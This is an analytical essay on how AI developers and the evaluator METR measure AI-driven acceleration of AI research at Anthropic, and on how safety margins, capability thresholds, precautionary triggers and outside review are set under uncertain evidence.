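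METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Opus 4.6 had been public for months without a credible report that it had automated a scientific field, and METR's tests also supported this conclusion. Anthropic had also privately shared other evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient. The verdict was probably right, but some of the best evidence for it came after Anthropic had released the model.

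### How well people judge their own speedup

METR distrusts such surveys partly because of its own experiment from early 2025, in which it randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to do some tasks with AI and others without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI had made them faster.

That result is now mostly out of date as a measure of AI. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers returning from the first study and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI could have caused a small slowdown. METR thinks AI probably did help, and perhaps by much more than estimated, because the experiment was missing the developers and tasks that benefited most. Developers who depend on AI have little reason to join a study that sometimes forbids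 them from using it.

The lesson about self-reports has held up better. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers that spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimates of the change in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. People may be using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time, which would explain the difference. A survey about speed can therefore exaggerate the benefit even when everyone answers accurately.

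Anthropic's own surveys produced rapidly rising speedup estimates. A post by wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, quotes a median speedup of 2 times among heavy users of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a median of 2 times for Opus 4.6 and an average of 4 times for Mythos Preview. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the average was about 12 times in informal polls, where employees voted with emoji on the workplace chat service Slack.

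Todd doubts the size of the earlier figures, partly because the people who use AI most were more likely to respond. He reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the true gain in labor productivity at about 1.6 times rather than 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for a literal fourfold gain, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its current situation and one in which nobody had AI but every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. Some respondents probably did not have this in mind when they picked a number.

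Surveys with a constant bias could still show a trend, and growth from 2 to 12 is hard to dismiss altogether. But the emoji poll used a different method from the earlier surveys, which may account for some of the growth.

Counting lines of code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that even so, coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

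### Why long-task tests run out of range

Another option is to measure what models can do without human help. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would take to do it. Testers give the model tasks of many lengths, fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find where the curve crosses 50%.

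This works well while the model fails most of the longest tasks. Once it succeeds at most of them, the crossing point is longer than any task the testers have tried. Suppose that the ten longest tasks would each take a person 16 hours, and that each doubling in length halves the odds of success. A model that solves seven of the ten has odds of 7 to 3, so its time horizon is 16 × 7/3, or about 37 hours. The table shows how much a few more successes would change the estimate.

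| 16-hour tasks solved | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 37 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 64 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 144 hours |
| 10 of 10 | No upper limit |

Two extra successes raise the estimate from about one working week to more than three. The testers also cannot check whether the odds keep halving at task lengths they have not tested. The British institute's 14-hour estimate for hacking had the same problem.

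Adding longer tasks helps, but someone has to find out how long people take to complete them. For a month-long task, this means paying several specialists for a month each or relying on an estimate. Long research projects also rarely have a single correct answer that a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

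A model that fails most day-long tasks is unlikely to be running a laboratory. Saturation, when a model passes nearly all of the tasks, mainly removes this reassurance, because such a model might or might not be running one. Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August assessment for this reason, according to Benzinga (2026).

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment started from how fast Anthropic's models were improving rather than how fast its employees were working. Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff (roughly 2.5 full-time equivalents) worked inside the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

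Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR included unreleased models, dating each from the day most employees could use it.

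The internal models matter because the public models fit two explanations. Mythos Preview could have been a one-time jump, after which progress continued at the old pace from a higher level. Or progress could have become permanently faster, in which case each new model would be further ahead of the old trend than the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule out the one-time jump. METR says more cautiously that they make a lasting change look more plausible.

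The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models to include or for METR's assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. That assumption matters because an index like this has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain among easy tasks need not represent the same progress as a ten-point gain among hard ones. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

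When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR also had to separate AI's contribution from other causes. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other non-AI factors had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Employees disagreed about the causes. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

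New techniques can also speed up progress without AI doing any research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributed an acceleration in three of four measures to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models existed well before October 2025, so their arrival does not easily explain the change METR measured. But a later technique could have had a similar effect.

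### Can researchers be 12 times as fast and progress only twice?

The employees' poll and METR's estimate do not necessarily conflict. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling overall progress requires people's work to speed up by much more than a factor of two. She is a METR employee but did not work on the assessment and writes in a personal capacity.

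In Anthropic's example, where computing power and algorithms each improve 3-fold a year, algorithms would have to advance three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally and uses a standard economic formula in which the rate of new discoveries grows with the square root of researchers' speed. To triple the rate of discovery without more computing power, researchers would have to work nine times as fast. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

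The same reasoning can translate reported speedups into overall progress. The table leaves out the extra difficulty of finding new ideas.

| Speedup of researchers' work | Where the figure comes from | Algorithms advance | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview | 1.3 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |
| 2 times | Survey median for Opus 4.6 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
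| 4 times | Survey average for Mythos Preview | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 12 times | October emoji polls | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

The last row is close to METR's estimate, as Cotra notices. But the match is weak confirmation, because the result depends heavily on how much researchers' work matters relative to experiments. If their work counts for a third instead of half, a 12-fold speedup in it speeds up overall progress to only about 1.6 times its old pace. So the polls can't show whether progress has doubled, even if the employees judged their own speed perfectly.

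### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Anthropic conceded in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

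No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In September, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.1 as low, partly because the model's effect on research was "in line with current trends". METR's tests of the model were consistent with this. But being in line with a trend is reassuring only if the trend is slow. If the rate of progress has already doubled, a new model that matches the trend keeps it at the doubled rate.

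Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Three days later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate of 1.9, published days earlier, and complained in a heading that "We Are Being Gaslit Here". A day later, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that the company as a whole had met the threshold.

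Anthropic and METR disagree about the facts much less than this sequence suggests. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's private estimate in August and METR's in November were both just under 2. Most of the remaining disagreement is about which quantity has to double and what baseline it should be compared with.

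| Comparison | Estimated speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| The same, using models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| A past pace 20% faster than Anthropic's (illustration) | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic's current pace without AI, if AI explains 80% of the increase | 1.6 times |

The choice of past pace matters because Anthropic's policy calls for twice the fastest rate that developers sustained before AI contributed much. METR used Anthropic's average over one period and warned that the company may have been unusually slow then. If so, 1.9 is too high for the policy's purposes. But AI may already have helped somewhat in 2025, in which case progress without it would have been slower and 1.9 is too low.

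The last row assumes that AI has to account for the whole doubling. At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72. Without AI, progress would be 1.18 times the old pace, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace with the same 80% share, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace. Cotra can reasonably reply that the policy requires only a doubling that automation plausibly explains, which is easier to meet.

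Anthropic's decision in November was about one model, Mythos 5.2, whereas METR measured the combined effect of every model, tool and habit at the company. Mythos 5.2 could therefore be below the threshold while Anthropic as a whole was above it, so the two announcements are logically compatible. But this also makes the verdict on the model less informative, since the pace of progress is not really a property of one model. Mowshowitz's objection is strong on this point, and the filing largely conceded it a day later.

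Even with an agreed definition, METR's interval would extend to both sides of 2, so it would not satisfy someone who requires proof that progress has doubled or someone who requires proof that it has not.

The same evidence could lead to different conclusions under OpenAI's policy. None of METR's estimates for Anthropic comes close to the Critical level of about five times the 2024 pace. A model reaches the High level if its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Someone who trusted surveys showing that employees worked several times as fast might conclude that a model had reached High, but someone who trusted only controlled experiments probably would not. OpenAI placed Astra below High in September.

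### Access, pay and confidentiality

METR could not have estimated any of this from outside Anthropic, and Anthropic set many of the terms of its access. The two had a confidentiality agreement for the review published in May, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything from the review.

If a company can quietly veto critical reviews, readers who see only favorable ones can't tell whether the company is safe or has suppressed the rest, even if it has never used the veto. METR had one protection against this. Anthropic allowed it to reveal throughout that a review was under way, so failing to publish the review would at least have raised questions.

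METR wanted future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive information, and the November terms were closer to this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

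Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can still examine the reasoning behind the estimate of 1.9, but not METR's reasons for attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends partly on that share, so the public has to trust METR's judgment about it.

Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate safety concern, since publishing methods for faster AI research could cause the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. The details are also commercially valuable, as McCandlish acknowledged, and outsiders can't tell whether safety or commercial interest decided any particular removal.

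Anthropic also influenced what METR could study. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records and employees for information about them.

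METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analyzing data. Refusing payment removes an obvious conflict of interest but leaves others. An evaluator needs access to do its work, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized the redactions. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work. Such conflicts will be hard to avoid, because AI companies often want to hire the people best qualified to assess them.

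METR still contradicted Anthropic under these terms. It published the 1.97 figure and challenged the public wording of the August report. But it did so on November 5, almost three months after the report came out. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by then, and it released Mythos 5.2 four days later.

A second evaluator could examine the same unredacted evidence and report only whether it agreed with METR, revealing very little that competitors could copy. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

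## Setting a safety margin and deciding under dispute

METR's estimate could not show whether Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, but Anthropic still had to decide which protections to apply. A developer can prepare for such cases by leaving a safety margin, which means starting safeguards at a capability level below the one it thinks is dangerous. If the margin is wide enough, the safeguards are already running while people argue about whether the model is dangerous.

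### Buffers in computing power and in risk

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. A model had to be far enough below a danger threshold that one with six times its effective compute would not reach it. Anthropic tested again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. If a model passed with the full buffer, effective compute could therefore still grow by a factor of 1.5 after the next test was due before reaching the sixfold limit.

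Nobody could tell whether a model had the full buffer, because a score on laboratory questions does not convert into an amount of computing power. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed little risk as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. It dropped the figure that month because, according to the policy's changelog, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. From then on, Anthropic required only "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would change a model's abilities.

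Anthropic was right that the number was more precise than the evidence behind it. But a fixed number let people ask whether the company had met it, and in 2024 nobody knew whether it had for one domain. It is much harder to show that a company has fallen short of an informal estimate.

A compute buffer also runs out sooner when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's later example, developers use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months. If progress is twice as fast (81-fold a year), they use it up in about five months.

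The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed measuring the gap in terms of risk instead. Its *Responsible Scaling* tentatively suggests setting the threshold for one level of safeguards at a hundredth of the annual risk that defines the next level. If the upper threshold were a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year before safeguards, the lower one would be 1 in a million. This expresses the margin in the unit people care about, but someone then has to estimate the risk. The estimates of outbreak risk that Parry and colleagues collected differed by at least twice as much as the proposed margin.

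### Warning levels below the threshold

Google DeepMind bases its safety margin on time. In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Under the current framework, an alert threshold flags a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. How far below the critical level the threshold should be therefore depends on how fast models are improving and how long the company waits between assessments. If faster progress makes the "safety buffer" inadequate, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. The framework states the buffer's purpose but not its size.

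In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that the company updated that month, describes these levels as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. An alert threshold warns that a severe danger is getting closer, whereas a model at a tracked level may already pose a significant but smaller danger. At a tracked level, the company assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, but it doesn't need the formal safety case that it requires at a critical level.

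### Safeguards without a finding of danger

A rule-out standard also creates a margin, because safeguards start while a model's status is still uncertain. Anthropic adopted such a standard in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, did not need stronger safeguards under it because the model was far enough below the lower biology threshold. But the model had improved somewhat on proxy tests for biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold.

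Anthropic decided to give its next top model stronger protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company did this because it wanted the protections ready before it might need them and because it expected to find faults that would take time to fix.

Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, so it released the model with them. It noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, at the same time without the stronger protections because its gains had been more modest.

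Separate AI models now read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to run it without safeguards. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

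Anthropic acknowledged that the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions, and running them took moderately more computing power. It said it might remove these protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Instead, it kept improving them, and Anthropic promises in its current policy to maintain or strengthen them.

Anthropic went further with Mythos 5 in June 2026. As *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out, the company introduced safeguards against both known and novel weapons, even though it found that the model had crossed only the threshold for known ones. Anthropic thought that without them, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1, holding its verdict on novel weapons "with some uncertainty".

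The verdict therefore made little difference to the public's use of the model, but it mattered more for protection against theft. Anthropic recommends that developers guard models that can help with known weapons against opportunistic thieves. For models past the upper threshold, it recommends security that would stop well-resourced attackers, roughly the fourth of five levels on RAND's scale. A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed the upper threshold would have raised the question of whether Anthropic's security met that standard.

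### What European and Californian rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly requires a safety margin. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable while "incorporating a safety margin", which must "be appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin has to allow for three things:

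- changes in the source of the risk, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment"
- errors in the assessment, such as "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments"
- safeguards that fail, for instance because someone gets around them

The code gives no number, but if a developer finds the risks unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must fix this before going ahead. Before putting a model on the market, it must also send the EU's AI Office a report that includes its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. Stating these conditions could be very useful. For example, a developer might write that its argument holds unless a new scaffold lets the model complete tasks twice as long, which other people can test.

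CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose for themselves how much risk to accept but must do so in advance, which reduces the temptation to loosen the standard just before a release. Developers may still update their frameworks, but must record how and why.

California's SB 53 does not mention safety margins. It requires a developer's published framework to describe how the developer approaches a list of subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment (text from AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer decides where to put the thresholds, how to test for them, which safeguards apply when they are reached, how to use outside assessors and whether to leave any margin. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

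SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but optimistic reading of ambiguous tests would probably fall under this exception. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue at stake in a major release.

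Earlier versions of the bill would have left less to developers' judgment. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee amended it to require developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold. The final law instead requires them to summarize their risk assessments and the results. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. A later Assembly analysis attributes this and other changes to opponents' concerns.

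In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. They argue that if a government acts too early, it may entrench rules that do not work, but if it waits, it may leave society exposed. On this view, California can use companies' reports to learn how well the companies' own standards work before writing any into law. However, a report is much less useful for this purpose if the company does not say how much room for error it left.

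### A worked example

Suppose that danger begins when a model can complete tasks that would take a skilled person 32 hours. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, and the developer tests its models every six months. Task length can therefore grow by 1.5 doublings between tests. The developer adds one doubling because attackers may get more out of the model than its testers did, and half a doubling for measurement error. The total margin is three doublings, so safeguards should start when a model can complete 4-hour tasks (32 ÷ 2³).

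For example, suppose a model scores just under 4 hours and therefore gets no safeguards. Six months later, a model that has kept up with the trend would score about 11 hours. With better elicitation it might score 23 hours. If the test also underestimated its ability by half a doubling, the true figure would be 32 hours, and the next test would come just in time.

Each row of the table changes one of these guesses and leaves the others alone.

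| Change | Total margin in doublings | Safeguards start at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 hours |
| Danger begins at 16-hour tasks | 3 | 2 hours |
| Ability doubles every two months | 4.5 | 1.4 hours |
| Ability doubles every eight months | 2.25 | 6.7 hours |
| Tests take place every three months | 2.25 | 6.7 hours |
| Attackers gain 2.8 doublings from better elicitation | 4.8 | 1.1 hours |
| Measurements can be two doublings too low | 4.5 | 1.4 hours |
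| Safeguards take three months to put in place | 3.75 | 2.4 hours |

The larger allowances for elicitation and measurement are realistic. In the British institute's tests, a larger token budget alone added 2.8 doublings to the length of hacking task that the best models completed. For measurement, two more successes on the longest tasks can raise an estimated time horizon by about two doublings.

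Differences between these guesses also compound. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous once it can do 16-hour tasks, expects ability to double every two months, and allows two doublings for elicitation and one for measurement would start safeguards at 15-minute tasks. Someone who puts the danger at 64-hour tasks, expects a doubling every eight months, and allows half a doubling for elicitation and a quarter for measurement would start them at about 23-hour tasks. Neither set of guesses is absurd, but the starting points differ by a factor of about 90.

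Adding up the allowances assumes that all the problems they cover occur at once. This is reasonable for growth between tests, which the developer expects, and for weak elicitation, which nearly always lowers the score. Measurement error can raise or lower the score, so a less cautious developer might leave it out. Leaving it out would raise the starting point in the original example only from 4 hours to 5.7 hours.

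The right allowance for weak elicitation also depends on the danger. Attackers may try much harder than a company's testers to get a model's help with a weapon. But Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does itself, so it may judge its thresholds for that capability partly by its own progress. A developer in that position could reasonably make a smaller allowance.

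Developers have the most control over how often they test. In the example, testing every three months instead of six reduces the margin needed by 0.75 doublings, provided the tests stay as good. If rushing made testers miss more than an extra 0.75 doublings of ability, testing more often would leave the developer worse off. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

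### When acting is worth the cost

A margin settles when safeguards start, but not whether a particular safeguard is worthwhile. For that, a developer can compare expected costs and benefits. It should act when

probability that the model has crossed × harm averted if it has > cost of acting.

Safeguards avert only part of the harm, because they sometimes fail and attackers may have other options. The burden they impose includes computing power, delays and the legitimate work that false alarms interrupt. Dividing that burden by the harm averted gives the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile.

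Suppose a model past the threshold could contribute to a $500 billion catastrophe. Each measure in the table, added to those above it, lowers the chance of that catastrophe by another percentage point, which averts $5 billion in expected harm. All figures are illustrative.

| Measure | Cost | Worth it if the probability of crossing exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous topics | $50 million | 1% |
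| Admit only vetted users | $1 billion | 20% |
| Delay the release by six months | $2.5 billion | 50% |

Suppose one evaluator puts the probability of crossing the threshold at 5% and another at 30%. Both should still support the filters and oppose the delay, so their dispute matters only for the decision to restrict access. A developer that sorts its options this way can spend its time on the disagreements that would change what it does.

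This also explains why "we cannot rule it out" was a reasonable basis for adding safeguards to Opus 4. The burden of the filters and security controls was small compared with the harm of a biological attack, so even a small probability justified them. It would be a poor argument for a long pause unless someone could show that the probability was substantial or that the pause would prevent much more harm.

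The company would calculate differently, because it pays most of the cost but would suffer only part of the harm. If it expected to bear a tenth of the damage, the filters would save it $500 million in expectation instead of $5 billion, and would be worthwhile only above a 10% probability. The other two measures cost more than $500 million, so they would never pay for themselves. A purely self-interested company that accepted the 5% estimate would not install even the filters, so it would provide less protection than the public would want even if it read every test correctly.

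Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards, because its own release would then probably add little risk. This reasoning is often correct for a single company. But if five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can correctly argue that its own safeguards would prevent very little harm while the other four have none. All five would then release models without safeguards, even though acting together would prevent most of the harm.

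### Do disputes defeat triggers?

A rule that takes effect when a model crosses a threshold may seem useless if nobody can establish when that has happened. Companies also wrote their early rules before the models those rules were meant to cover existed, and Anthropic described its 2023 policy as partly "building the airplane while flying it".

The Opus 4 decision is good evidence against this position. Anthropic never had to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold, because uncertainty was enough to start the safeguards. The prospect of reaching the threshold also changed what the company did beforehand. Anthropic reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (February 2026) that the policy gave it a reason to build increasingly accurate filters, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is the company's account of its own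 policy, but the filters exist and the other frameworks are public.

Someone who wants to abandon triggers would also have to propose another way to decide when extra safeguards are needed. A company that waits for conclusive evidence has still chosen to release the model without those safeguards in the meantime. That choice needs justification as much as any other, and ambiguous test results do not justify it.

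The objection is much stronger for costly measures. A company can install filters on suspicion alone, but few will delay a major product for months on that basis, particularly if their competitors carry on. Triggers for such measures need either better evidence or an agreement that also binds competitors.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic hoped that its thresholds would help bring about such agreements. When a model reached one, the company would protect its own model and use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. By February 2026, it had concluded that this plan had mostly failed. Anthropic had found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and several models had come close to one without clearly crossing it.

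The company gives biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out by then. The company applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty gave it "a weak external case" for action by others.

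People inside the company accepted the case for precaution more easily because the company was spending its own money and they considered the cost reasonable. A legislator who wants to impose the same cost on every developer has to answer companies that dispute the danger, and a competitor may suspect that the warning is self-serving.

The earlier a precautionary trigger goes off, the weaker the evidence of danger it provides. If a company always acts once the probability that a model has crossed the danger threshold reaches 5%, and most cases are close to that figure, about 19 in 20 of its alarms will concern models that have not crossed it. This can be an excellent policy for preventing disasters, but outsiders learn from an alarm only that the model might be dangerous. The company could make its case much clearer by publishing the probability alongside the decision. Readers could then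 judge whether that probability justified acting, given how bad they think a false alarm or a missed danger would be. Over many models, they could also check whether the company's estimates were accurate.

Besides ambiguity, Anthropic cites two other reasons for changing its policy. The political climate favored competitiveness over safety, and no company could put some of the planned safeguards in place alone. A RAND report describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". So even if everyone had agreed that a model had crossed an upper threshold, Anthropic might have been unable to do what its old policy required. It considered defining the upper safeguards so that they would be easy to comply with, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

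The new policy keeps a few binding triggers. Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed if it develops a model past its AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise to match its competitors' safety measures if they all have strong ones. To apply these promises, Anthropic has to judge its competitors' models as well as its own, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so. The new triggers are open to more disputes than the old ones as a result.

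### Objections to wider margins

A safety margin allows for poor evidence by starting safeguards earlier. The worked example shows that people can disagree about a margin at least as much as about a threshold, because each allowance is a guess. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards can make every allowance slightly smaller.

The guesses are easier to check than the threshold. Evaluators can retest an old model with newer methods and measure what the original testers missed, whereas there is no safe way to find out whether danger begins at 16 or 32 hours. If the best later scores are typically two doublings above the scores at release, an allowance of one doubling is too small. The EU code refers to the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which retesting would help establish. Within a few years, regulators could have a record for each developer and use it to set that developer's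 margin.

Another objection is that a wide margin sets the trigger so low that every new model meets it. The best models in the British institute's hacking tests manage tasks of about 14 hours, so a 4-hour starting point would already cover them and every stronger model after them. This is not much of a problem for safeguards that place little burden on companies. Anthropic has run its biology filters since 2025, and nobody needs to decide for each new model whether they are necessary. But if the early trigger required a six-month delay, companies would have to delay every release, and they would probably rewrite the rule.

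Intermediate warning levels would help with this. In the example, a developer could start filtering dangerous topics once the system can do 4-hour tasks, restrict access at 8 hours and tighten security against theft at 16. A measurement off by one doubling would then put the developer one step too high or too low, instead of making the difference between full protection and none. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding such levels for biology while keeping the main thresholds as red lines. Google DeepMind's tracked levels are already a version of this, and Anthropic accepts that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research "may be sensible".

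More levels also mean more boundaries to argue about, but each argument is about a smaller step, so a company has less to gain from winning it. The company might still read every boundary slightly in its own favor, and the small gains would add up. Extra levels do little to make its judgments accountable to outsiders. Google DeepMind, for example, can move its own alert thresholds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April edition, praises the tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with "limited external accountability".

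### Risk reports and outside judges

Anthropic deals with ambiguous thresholds mainly by explaining its reasoning at length. Its risk reports cover what its models can do, who might misuse them, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. A report can describe a model that is probably not dangerous but might be, which a yes-or-no determination cannot do well. It can also take account of safeguards, so a company can argue that a model is safe to release without understating what the model can do.

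But a risk report does not by itself stop anything. Anthropic describes the goals in its accompanying safety roadmap as public targets, not "hard commitments". With an old-style trigger, employees and outsiders knew in advance what would happen if a model reached a capability threshold. If reports replace such triggers completely, the company can accurately describe a rising risk every few months and carry on each time.

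Outside review could make the reports harder to ignore, depending on when it happens. Under its current policy, Anthropic sends a report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. The company hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, but does not yet require this. An outside organization also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

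Whether Anthropic must get an outside review depends on its own judgment that a model has passed its AI research threshold, which is the judgment open to dispute. If it wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, it has no duty to let outsiders check that decision unless its oversight trust asks for a review. Reviewing every report would avoid this circularity but cost more. A cheaper alternative is to require a review whenever Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has passed the threshold, since a second opinion is most valuable in those cases.

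Anthropic favors having an independent arbiter judge developers' safety arguments. The arbiter would face the same ambiguous tests as the developers, so its verdicts would not necessarily be more accurate. But it would not profit from a release, and it could hold every developer to the same margin. This would also help with the problem of the five companies, because no developer would have to worry that its competitors were getting easier treatment.

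An arbiter would have biases of its own. A regulator that approves a model later used in an attack will face an inquiry, while few people will notice the medical research that its caution delayed. It might therefore demand too much protection, just as a company tends to accept too little. Either bias would be easier to spot if the arbiter published how likely it thought each kind of mistake was and how much harm it expected from each. The arbiter would also need staff who understand the tests, access to unreleased models, and safeguards against influence from companies that might want to hire its staff.

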